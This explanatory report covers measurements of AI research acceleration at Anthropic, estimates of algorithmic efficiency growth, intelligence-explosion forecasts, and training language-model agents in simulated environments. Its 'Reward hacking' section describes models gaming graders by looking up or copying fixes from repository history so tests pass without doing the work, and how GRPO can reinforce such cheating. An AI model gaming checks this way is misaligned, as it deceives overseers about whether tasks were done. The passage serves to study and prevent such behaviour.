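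The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the spread of task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

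Based on all its evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own central estimate, given in a private report, was close to this, at just below two times. In August, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

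Readers can check only part of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it said these details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose where the redactions mattered to its conclusions.

METR's explanation for the speed-up rests on even less public evidence. The team confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. They thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The 80% figure was a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure of their own, and one employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

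The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a comment on the findings. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, so it may have had the same jump later. This fits METR's view that other factors mattered at the start. The public scores can't show which explanation is right, because either a late jump from reinforcement learning or help from AI could produce a single increase in the rate of improvement. Continued acceleration would be better evidence for AI's role, since better models should help researchers more.

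If AI did cause most of a doubling, it must have made researchers several times as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, reasons that AI speeds up software progress but not the growth of training compute, so software progress must be perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and compute contribute equally to software progress, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises her guess to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. This calculation assumes that the growth of R&D compute did not also speed up.

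### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli argues that growth in R&D compute probably did speed up. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not R&D compute, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips. In his model, if AI makes researchers *K* times as productive and the price of compute is constant, the company's best response is to multiply its R&D compute by *K* too. AI then multiplies the pace of progress by *K*^0.55 and the added compute multiplies it by *K*^0.45, so AI accounts for 55% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale.

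Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, describes how Tadepalli applies this division to METR's 80%. He attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to R&D compute, and the remaining 20% to other factors. The table, which assumes that AI has doubled researchers' productivity, shows how the result changes if Anthropic added less compute than the model recommends.

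| Increase in R&D compute | Pace from AI and compute together | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 times | 80% |
| 1.41 times | 1.71 times | 57% |
| 1.66 times | 1.84 times | 50% |
| 2 times | 2 times | 44% |

AI's share falls below half only if R&D compute rises by more than about 66% for each doubling of productivity. The share also depends on how credit is divided. In the last row, it is 37% if AI is credited with what it adds before the extra compute arrives, and 51% if AI is credited with what would be lost without it.

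The assumption of a constant price is doubtful. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting a chip had risen about 30% in 2026. That is a much smaller rise than METR's figure requires. In Tadepalli's model, AI keeps 80% of the joint effect only if additional compute becomes about 2.5 times as expensive with each doubling. But the rental price may understate the cost. Anthropic can also take chips away from customers, but that would have meant turning down a lot of business in the first quarter of 2026, when its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion.

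Tadepalli infers the increase in R&D compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the company's spending figures only partly support him. Its total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, so much of that growth had already contributed to the earlier, slower pace of progress. Spending then grew much faster than this trend, from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third. A large share of that increase could have gone to research, but it could also have gone to serving customers.

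Tadepalli also assumes that METR's 80% includes the effect of any additional R&D compute. If METR had already excluded that effect, dividing the 80% again would count compute twice. METR's reasons for the figure are redacted.

Both percentages could be right if they refer to different counterfactuals. Suppose Anthropic bought the additional R&D compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. Without AI, the company would have had neither the productivity gain nor the additional compute, so AI caused the full 80%. With AI but without the additional compute, the acceleration would have been much smaller. The second case matters more for regulation, and Tadepalli takes it as a reason to favour limits on R&D compute. In his model, if AI doubled researchers' productivity while a limit kept R&D compute constant, the pace would rise 1.46-fold instead of doubling.

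## Getting more capability from the same compute

Successful experiments give developers methods that reach the same result with less compute. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. Seven years later, the programmer Andrej Karpathy spent $73 to train nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes about a factor of six of this drop in cost to cheaper hardware. That leaves a factor of roughly 100 for better software, which means software efficiency almost doubled every year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, though, and estimates of the yearly software gain that include larger models range from about 3 to 60 times.

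### Two ways to measure the growth

The simpler method is to choose a fixed level of capability and list the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The analyst plots their compute against their release dates and fits a line, whose slope shows how fast the compute requirement is falling. This needs little theory, but each line is fitted to only a handful of models. Because the method selects models that seem to have used the least compute, one underestimate can determine the slope.

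The other method fits an equation to many models at once, with capability depending on compute and date. The analyst credits software with any improvement that compute doesn't explain. This method uses more of the data, but the estimate depends on the form of the equation.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the second method to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It adapted the Chinchilla loss formula so that the value of each parameter and each token grew by a fixed percentage every year. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of just under threefold a year. The 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a gain of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives roughly the same range. The study covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models appeared.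 Its best-known figure, a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, comes from extrapolating the yearly rate, and no models in the data show a gain of even 10,000-fold.

Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with their capability score in place of loss. Their equation is

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the software. To find *k*, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

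That figure depends heavily on *k*, which is estimated from only 12 models. The first two Llama families imply fivefold and fourfold gains a year, but Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The less extra compute seems to help, the more of the observed improvement the equation attributes to software. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it.

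A fitted equation can also give a wrong estimate when developers differ in skill. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given date, but *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds differences of up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the equation counts some of the methods' effect as an effect of compute, and the estimate for software is too low. The estimate is too high if the best methods belong to laboratories that are short of compute. Epoch AI reports a calculation by Parker Whitfill in which true growth could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate for this reason.

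The highest estimates come from the first method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines Epoch AI's compute figures with scores on an index of ten benchmarks for models released between 2023 and 2025. It draws a separate line for the compute needed to reach each capability level, with levels spaced five index points apart. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement of each line's reliability gives a 57-fold fall, which the title rounds to 60.

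The lines' slopes range from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with apparently far less, but training methods don't improve that much in a week. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, both widely thought to be inefficient, were driving the result. When the author reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew the claim but noted that this was a large change for two data points.

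Other remaining problems make training look more efficient than it is. Newer models may be tuned to the benchmarks or may have seen the questions in training, and reasoning models get part of their score from extra computation during use, which the study doesn't count. The median is the safer of the two figures because a few extreme lines can't move it much.

Even if the figure of 16 were correct, it wouldn't contradict the estimate of 6, because catching up is easier than leading. A developer who is catching up knows that the capability is achievable, may have read how others achieved it, and can train on the leading model's outputs. Catch-up rates therefore show how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. They are weaker evidence of how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing.

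In an informal essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, one researcher's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year once post-training is included. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets 2.5-fold a year. He gives most weight to the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science benchmark, because he wants to estimate how many AI researchers a given stock of chips could support.

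| Source | Evidence | What becomes cheaper | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Pretraining to a given loss | about 3× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, with *k* from 12 Llama models | Training to a given capability score | about 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Most efficient models, 2023–2025 | Catching up to a given benchmark score | 16× or 57× | 2–200× (author's overall view) |
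| Essay in Epoch AI's newsletter | The writer's judgement, based on earlier studies | All training, including post-training | about 10× | 2–50× |
| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates | Mainly running a model at a given score | about 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

The ranges are too wide to support a precise claim such as "software improves threefold a year". Gains of several-fold a year are plausible, since different methods and data sets are all consistent with them. But the methods share some weaknesses, including poor compute figures and almost no data on post-training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

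### Looking for the individual improvements

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain every year would compound to about a million-fold between them. Their designs don't differ enough to make a gain that large easy to believe. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find the specific changes behind the 22,000-fold figure.

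The team first ran ablations, experiments that undo one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. They tested newer ways of encoding word order, keeping the numbers inside the network stable, and adjusting the weights. Most of these cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. With everything combined, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, a small modern model needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements evidently overlap. Including published estimates for changes they could not test, such as better text, brought the total to about 76, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

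Researchers found most of the missing gain in scale-dependent improvements, which are changes in method that help more as training compute grows. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives multi-query attention as an example of a method that matters only in large models. It saves memory when a model is used, but small models have memory to spare, so they gain little from it. Layer normalization, by contrast, keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, which helped the small networks of 2016 and still helps today.

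### Why the Transformer's lead grows

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a memory of fixed size, while a Transformer can use every earlier token in the passage directly. The difference matters little for a very small model, which can learn only simple patterns that mostly depend on the last few words. A larger model can learn subtler patterns, so losing an earlier detail from memory hurts its predictions more. This likely explains why the gap between the two grows with model size, though the experiments measured only the gap.

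Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at many sizes. The loss above the irreducible minimum fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where *C* is training compute. The compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer therefore grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage by about 2.4. In the latest version of the paper, the measured advantage is 7.9-fold at around 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29-fold at around 3 × 10¹⁶. A Transformer without the improvements made after 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so the benefit of those improvements grows little with scale.

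The other scale-dependent change is the switch from the 2020 scaling laws to Chinchilla's division of compute between parameters and text. The two rules give similar results for small runs and move apart for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues then extended all their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Compute saved at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
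|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. By this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of inventions came from these two, whose benefits grew as developers bought more compute. The figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total. Better text, better ways of splitting it into tokens, and many small improvements could explain the difference, but so could an error in either figure.

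The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and its training took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 budget is about 60,000 times larger, and no one has trained an LSTM at that scale to check the estimate. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the curves fixed to their measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every case, so the estimate of their share, 88%, is more robust than the estimated total of 3,360.

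Several details of the experiments could also change the result. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the models read passages of only 128 tokens, which gives a Transformer little chance to use its better access to distant text. The Chinchilla figure of 3.7 depends on the published constants of the loss formula. Later work corrected those constants, which lowers the figure to about 2.4.

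Because efficiency gains can depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older design is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large models that all use a mixture of experts, a Transformer design that activates only part of the network for each token. They assume this design needs half the compute of an ordinary Transformer at any scale. The efficiency of the series grows by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Both comparisons are correct, and neither involves a new invention. A measured trend of 63% a year therefore doesn't guarantee that next year's methods will be better than this year's.

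The assumption about mixtures of experts may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which their advantage keeps growing with compute. The estimates differ widely, with one study estimating a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰. If either study is right, scale-dependent changes account for more than 88%.

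### How much came from better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not measure what better text contributes. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text or the reverse. Loss on any one collection would have favoured models trained on similar text, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

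At a training budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains hardly depended on each other, and the sum of their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, close to the figure for nanochat. For nanochat too, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that text contributed more than learning algorithms, by a ratio of eight to five.

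Training text improved a lot. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Recent collections such as UltraFineWeb draw on copies of the whole web, and their makers train a program to predict which pages will improve a model.

These results conflict with Gundlach's less than they appear to. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their figure of 3.7 leaves out the switch to Transformers, the largest item in Gundlach's table. Their small models would also have missed most of the benefit of changes that help only at large scale. For small models after 2019, better training text mattered more than better model design.

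Strict filtering may be less useful for large models, as Patel and Han themselves argue. A small model can hold only a limited amount of knowledge, so bad text takes up capacity that better text could use, while a large model has capacity left over and can learn from mediocre text without losing much. Strict filtering also shrinks the collection. A model that needs trillions of tokens would then have to train on the same pages dozens of times, which works less well than training on a larger and slightly worse collection. Developers make this problem worse when they train models on far more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

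Patel and Han also think their method undervalues research on model design. Much of that research made huge training runs possible by preventing the numbers in the network from growing out of control or fitting the work into the chips' memory. Those problems rarely arise in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/60,000 of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

### Text written by models

Patel and Han did not test synthetic text, which is training text that models write or rewrite. Developers use it widely. Ordinary web pages contain few clear explanations of the skills a developer wants to teach, and a model can produce many at the right level and in the right format. The Epoch AI essay calls synthetic text and distillation the strongest part of the case that data explains most gains in efficiency. Its example is DistilBERT, a student model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer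 parameters and 3% of the training compute.

DistilBERT's 3% leaves out the compute used to train its teacher model. Distillation therefore saves nothing for the first developer to reach a capability, though it can save a great deal for those who follow. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, as far as they could identify them. MIRI's study kept them, which makes sense for measuring catch-up because followers have stronger models to learn from. This choice probably explains part of the gap between the estimates of 6 and 16. It can't explain all fast estimates, since some studies tried to leave out distilled models and still found rapid gains.

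Synthetic text could become more important as developers use up the web, because filtering a fixed stock of human writing can improve models only so much. Careless training on models' own output can make models worse. If synthetic text can't extend the stock without causing that harm, Patel and Han expect the main source of pretraining gains to stall, though they have no evidence that this is happening. According to the Epoch AI essay, models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than methods that depend on scale.

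### Why the interval of measurement matters

If many past gains needed growing compute, software might improve more slowly once compute stops growing. This matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Forecasters often judge how likely this is from *r*, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the simplest models, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07, so a modest error in measured efficiency could reverse the forecast. He finds that the rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all his other inputs together.

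Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent methods inflate *r* but argues that the effect is probably small. He illustrates it with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better methods in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But the new methods also had three times the compute. For a fair test, the company should also use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

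The bias comes from growth in compute between the discovery of a method and its measurement, so it shrinks if the company measures more often. Based on the Transformer's exponents, a year of fivefold growth in compute would inflate the measured gain from one equally scale-dependent invention by a factor of about 1.9, and three months at that rate would inflate it by about 1.2. Studies that compare today's models with an LSTM include many years of such growth. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare methods every few months. If so, their internal figures would be much less inflated than the historical ones.

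The companies haven't published enough to confirm this, and Davidson asks them to release both calculations. His example also shows that a small bias can matter. Going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the yearly growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, measured in logarithms, which would reduce an *r* of 1.07 to about 0.8. Measuring every three months would remove most of that error, but *r* would still be very close to 1.

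More frequent measurement also can't show which methods researchers would have found without larger runs. Forethought argues that scale makes some inventions easier to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, but a careful researcher might miss the difference in a small experiment. If compute were fixed, researchers could stop making such discoveries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests, more optimistically, that researchers who knew their compute would stay fixed might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Leading developers have had little reason to try this because their compute has kept growing.

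## Training language-model agents in simulated environments

The estimates of software efficiency mostly leave out reinforcement learning, although developers have put much of their recent effort into it, especially to train agents. Agents are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

### One training step

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies for Epoch AI in January 2026, describe tasks in which a model has to fix a bug in a code repository. The prompt is an instruction to fix the bug, the environment supplies the code and the tools for reading, editing and running it, and the grader is a set of tests, some of which fail until the bug is fixed.

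The model might begin with a command that searches the code for a function named in an error message. The environment runs the command and returns the output. The model uses the output to write its next command, repeating this until it marks the job finished or reaches the step limit. The grader then runs the tests and scores the attempt 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail.

A single score gives the training program little to go on, so it starts several fresh copies of the environment and has the model attempt the same task in each. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

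advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts slightly more likely and those in the failed attempts slightly less likely, in proportion to the advantage. It typically stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by about 20%, to keep any single update from changing the model too much.

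Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, including those in a wrong turn on the way to a correct fix. Wrong turns are more common in failed attempts, so the model should still learn to avoid them, but only over many attempts. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) normally used 768 attempts for each update of the model, 16 at each of 48 maths problems. Of the 80 chips in a typical run, 64 generated attempts and 16 updated the weights.

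Much of the effect of reinforcement learning is to change how often a model uses approaches it already has. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on maths and compared its solutions to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those strategies may be new, but the original model may have used others too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts.

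### Why difficulty matters

If all eight attempts at a task fail, or all eight pass, every score equals the average. Every advantage is then zero, so the weights don't change, although the developer still pays for running the attempts.

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and a 73% chance in 64. Hard tasks are therefore usable if the developer can run many attempts at each one. A task the model never solves may be impossible, so a careful builder has another person try to solve it without seeing the answer.

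The right task difficulty changes as the model improves. Tasks that were once too hard become learnable, and a developer may retire a task once the model succeeds at it about 70% of the time. Khatri and colleagues dropped problems that the model had solved at least 90% of the time, which raised the performance the model eventually reached.

Partial credit can make some tasks useful for training even when no attempt fully completes them. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) breaks each task into conditions that a program can check at the end, such as whether an order now has the right delivery address. The score is the share of conditions met. An attempt that meets three of five conditions earns more than one that meets two, and the model can learn from the difference. Checking the final state also allows for different routes to the same result, which a comparison with a single reference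 answer would not.

### Reward hacking

A grader measures success imperfectly, and reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that scores well. Reward hacking occurs when a model gets a high score without doing the task. In the bug-fixing example, the model might search the internet for the solution, or copy it from the repository's history if the builder has left later versions of the code there. The tests would pass, so training would make the model more likely to take the same shortcut again.

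GRPO reinforces a passing attempt more strongly when fewer attempts in its group pass. If one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1.0 for each passing attempt when half the group passes. On a very hard task, the only attempt that passes may be one that cheated, and training then reinforces the cheating more strongly than an honest success on an easier task. Difficult tasks therefore need the most reliable graders.

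Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a task's most important quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. Builders look for exploits, repair the environment or grader, and test again, often many times, but they can't remove every gap this way. Many fixes may pass the same tests, and a grader that only runs those tests scores them all equally, even though some are much better engineered than others.

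### Replicas of websites and office software

Developers first built environments for coding and maths because the answers are easy to check. They have since expanded into office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets, often using replicas of commercial software. In a copy of Airbnb, for example, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. The model reads a structured description of the page, clicks and types, and the grader checks its answer. In a spreadsheet replica, the task might be to make a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution.

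A developer can run thousands of copies of a replica at once and reset each to the same starting point. This is difficult on real websites, and some companies don't want agents on their sites. Amazon, for example, blocks most agents. But a replica is useful only if it behaves enough like the original. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many replicas are buggy websites, quickly generated with AI, that are useless for training. If the "submit" button doesn't work, a model that does everything right still fails, and training pushes it away from the correct actions.

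A website replica costs about $20,000, though one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. One replica can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads the cost. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and a few complex software tasks cost as much as $20,000. A customer that wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

Buying cheaper tasks can cost a developer more overall. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training. Choosing a $200 task over a $2,000 one saves $1,800, but if the cheaper task is faulty, the developer wastes about $2,400 of compute.

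Total spending is harder to establish. In September 2025, *The Information* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The company's compute and infrastructure cost almost ten times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, but that covers much more than environments, for which there is no separate public figure.

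Quality control is a constraint as well as money. The environment companies told Barber and Denain that they could find experts to write tasks but struggled to manage them and check their work. For example, contractors may have a language model write a task and never check that it can be solved. One founder said the company's revenue was limited by the difficulty of producing more tasks of sufficient quality.

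### Environments written by AI

Language models can produce environments far more cheaply. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a system that generated 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks in total. Given the names of 100 popular websites, GPT-5 proposed 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop or a travel service. For each scenario, it wrote ten tasks a user might want done, then designed a database to support them and filled it with invented records.

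GPT-5 then wrote the tools through which an agent reads and changes the database. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. The system ran each part as it was finished and returned any error messages to GPT-5 for correction, up to five times. The process cost 57 cents per environment. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same method in their own system and put the cost at $4.10 per environment, still thousands of times less than the cost of a website replica.

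Wang and colleagues trained models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 526 of the environments and tested them on three benchmarks from other sources. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 53.8 to 65.9 on a test of tool calls, from 26.4% to 33.5% on customer-service tasks, and from 6.7% to 11.2% on a set of real online tools. On the tool-call test, the gain was 26.7 points for the easiest group of tasks but only 1.1 for the hardest.

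Wang and colleagues found that training required a variety of environments. When they trained the smallest model on only ten, its benchmark scores fell sharply, probably because it learned habits that worked only in those ten. Training on 100 environments improved its scores substantially, and training on 526 improved them further.

In a sample of 100 environments, one AI judge found bugs in 74% and another in 83%, though many of the bugs affected only unusual inputs. The judges thought that faults made 12–14% of tasks impossible to complete. Each of the three models never solved about a quarter of its tasks during training. Some of those tasks were probably too hard, but the models learned nothing from them under GRPO, whether they were faulty or too hard.

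Because of such faults, Wang and colleagues graded attempts with both code and a language model. A program compares the database before and after the attempt, and GPT-5 then reads that comparison together with the record of the agent's actions. With this combined grader, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 65.9 on the tool-call test, compared with 60.0 when code alone graded the attempts and 55.5 when a language model judged them without the database comparison. The combined grader is still noisy. When GPT-5.1 judged the same attempts five times, its verdict changed in about 9% of cases.

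The scoring rules ended an attempt with a penalty if the model formatted a tool call incorrectly. This taught the models to write valid calls but also discouraged them from declining to use a tool, which is probably why the 8-billion-parameter model's score on hallucination tests fell from 76.4 to 70.8.

Automated quality control can catch some faults before training. Song and colleagues generated 191 environments and had one AI agent try out the tools while another checked whether each tool behaved correctly. They discarded any environment that passed less than 85% of 100 trials. But they tested the tools before writing the tasks, so a task could be impossible even when every tool worked. Wang and colleagues' judges rated about half of the tasks in a sample of these environments as blocked, although this was a comparison with a competing system. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) find in *Agentic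 Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that methods for checking correctness are well developed, but methods for measuring an environment's diversity, complexity and realism are not.

A developer can also have a language model simulate the environment by generating a plausible response to each action, instead of coding it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers both approaches in a survey of text-based simulated worlds. Coded environments are more consistent, because a database keeps a record of earlier changes, such as an order cancelled ten steps ago. They are also faster, since a model-simulated environment needs a call to a large model at every step. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 52.5 on the tool-call test after training in environments simulated by GPT-5, slightly below its score before training. The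 results on customer service were much closer, at 31.3% for model-simulated environments and 33.5% for coded ones.

### How far more compute helps

With a supply of tasks and graders, a developer can keep training for longer. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) to find out what this achieves. They combined the best methods they tested into a recipe called ScaleRL and described its progress with an S-shaped curve:

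R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

*C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and *R(C)* is the average success rate on problems held back from training. *R0* is the success rate at the start, and *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches. *Cmid* is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Their longest run, with an 8-billion-parameter model, had a *Cmid* of 10,909 GPU-hours, a *B* of 1.70 and an *A* of 0.645. With these values, a model that started with a success rate of 30% would reach 47%, halfway to the ceiling, after 10,909 GPU-hours. After 50,000 it would have made 93% of the possible gain and reached 62.1%. Doubling the compute to 100,000 GPU-hours would add only 1.6 points. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the second half of the run followed it closely. A power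 law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

Because of the ceiling, a developer who keeps training the same model on the same problems with the same method eventually gains almost nothing from extra compute. Changing one of those conditions can raise the ceiling. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, and a larger model reached 0.710. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. After Khatri and colleagues combined all their improvements, however, removing any one of them barely changed the ceiling.

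Short experiments are misleading when training runs have different ceilings. A run with 768 attempts per update learned faster than the longest run, which used 2,048, but had a lower ceiling. If both started at 30%, the fitted curves put the smaller batch ahead by 54% to 37% after 5,000 GPU-hours, and the larger batch doesn't catch up until nearly 40,000. A laboratory that compared them only on short runs would choose the wrong batch size for a long run. Fitting a curve to each run can reveal the difference in ceilings, but only if the runs are long enough to show where they begin to flatten.

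Many runs never get that far. Near the middle of the S-curve, each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points, so a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits just as well. Each doubling there adds about ten points for the longest run in Khatri and colleagues' study, with the assumed 30% start. Cheng and colleagues fitted both forms to two runs and found the fits nearly indistinguishable. When they extended training to almost twice the compute, the log-linear fit better predicted the results of the model trained only on maths, while the S-curve was better for the model trained on maths and code, which had begun to level off. They also cite Meta, which reported log-linear gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model.

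A log-linear fit is therefore a reasonable choice for a short forecast when the data show no sign of flattening. It can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually predict a success rate above 100%. When Cheng and colleagues used both forms to predict benchmark scores, the predictions were less reliable for coding and planning than for maths.

### More environments, more tasks or more attempts

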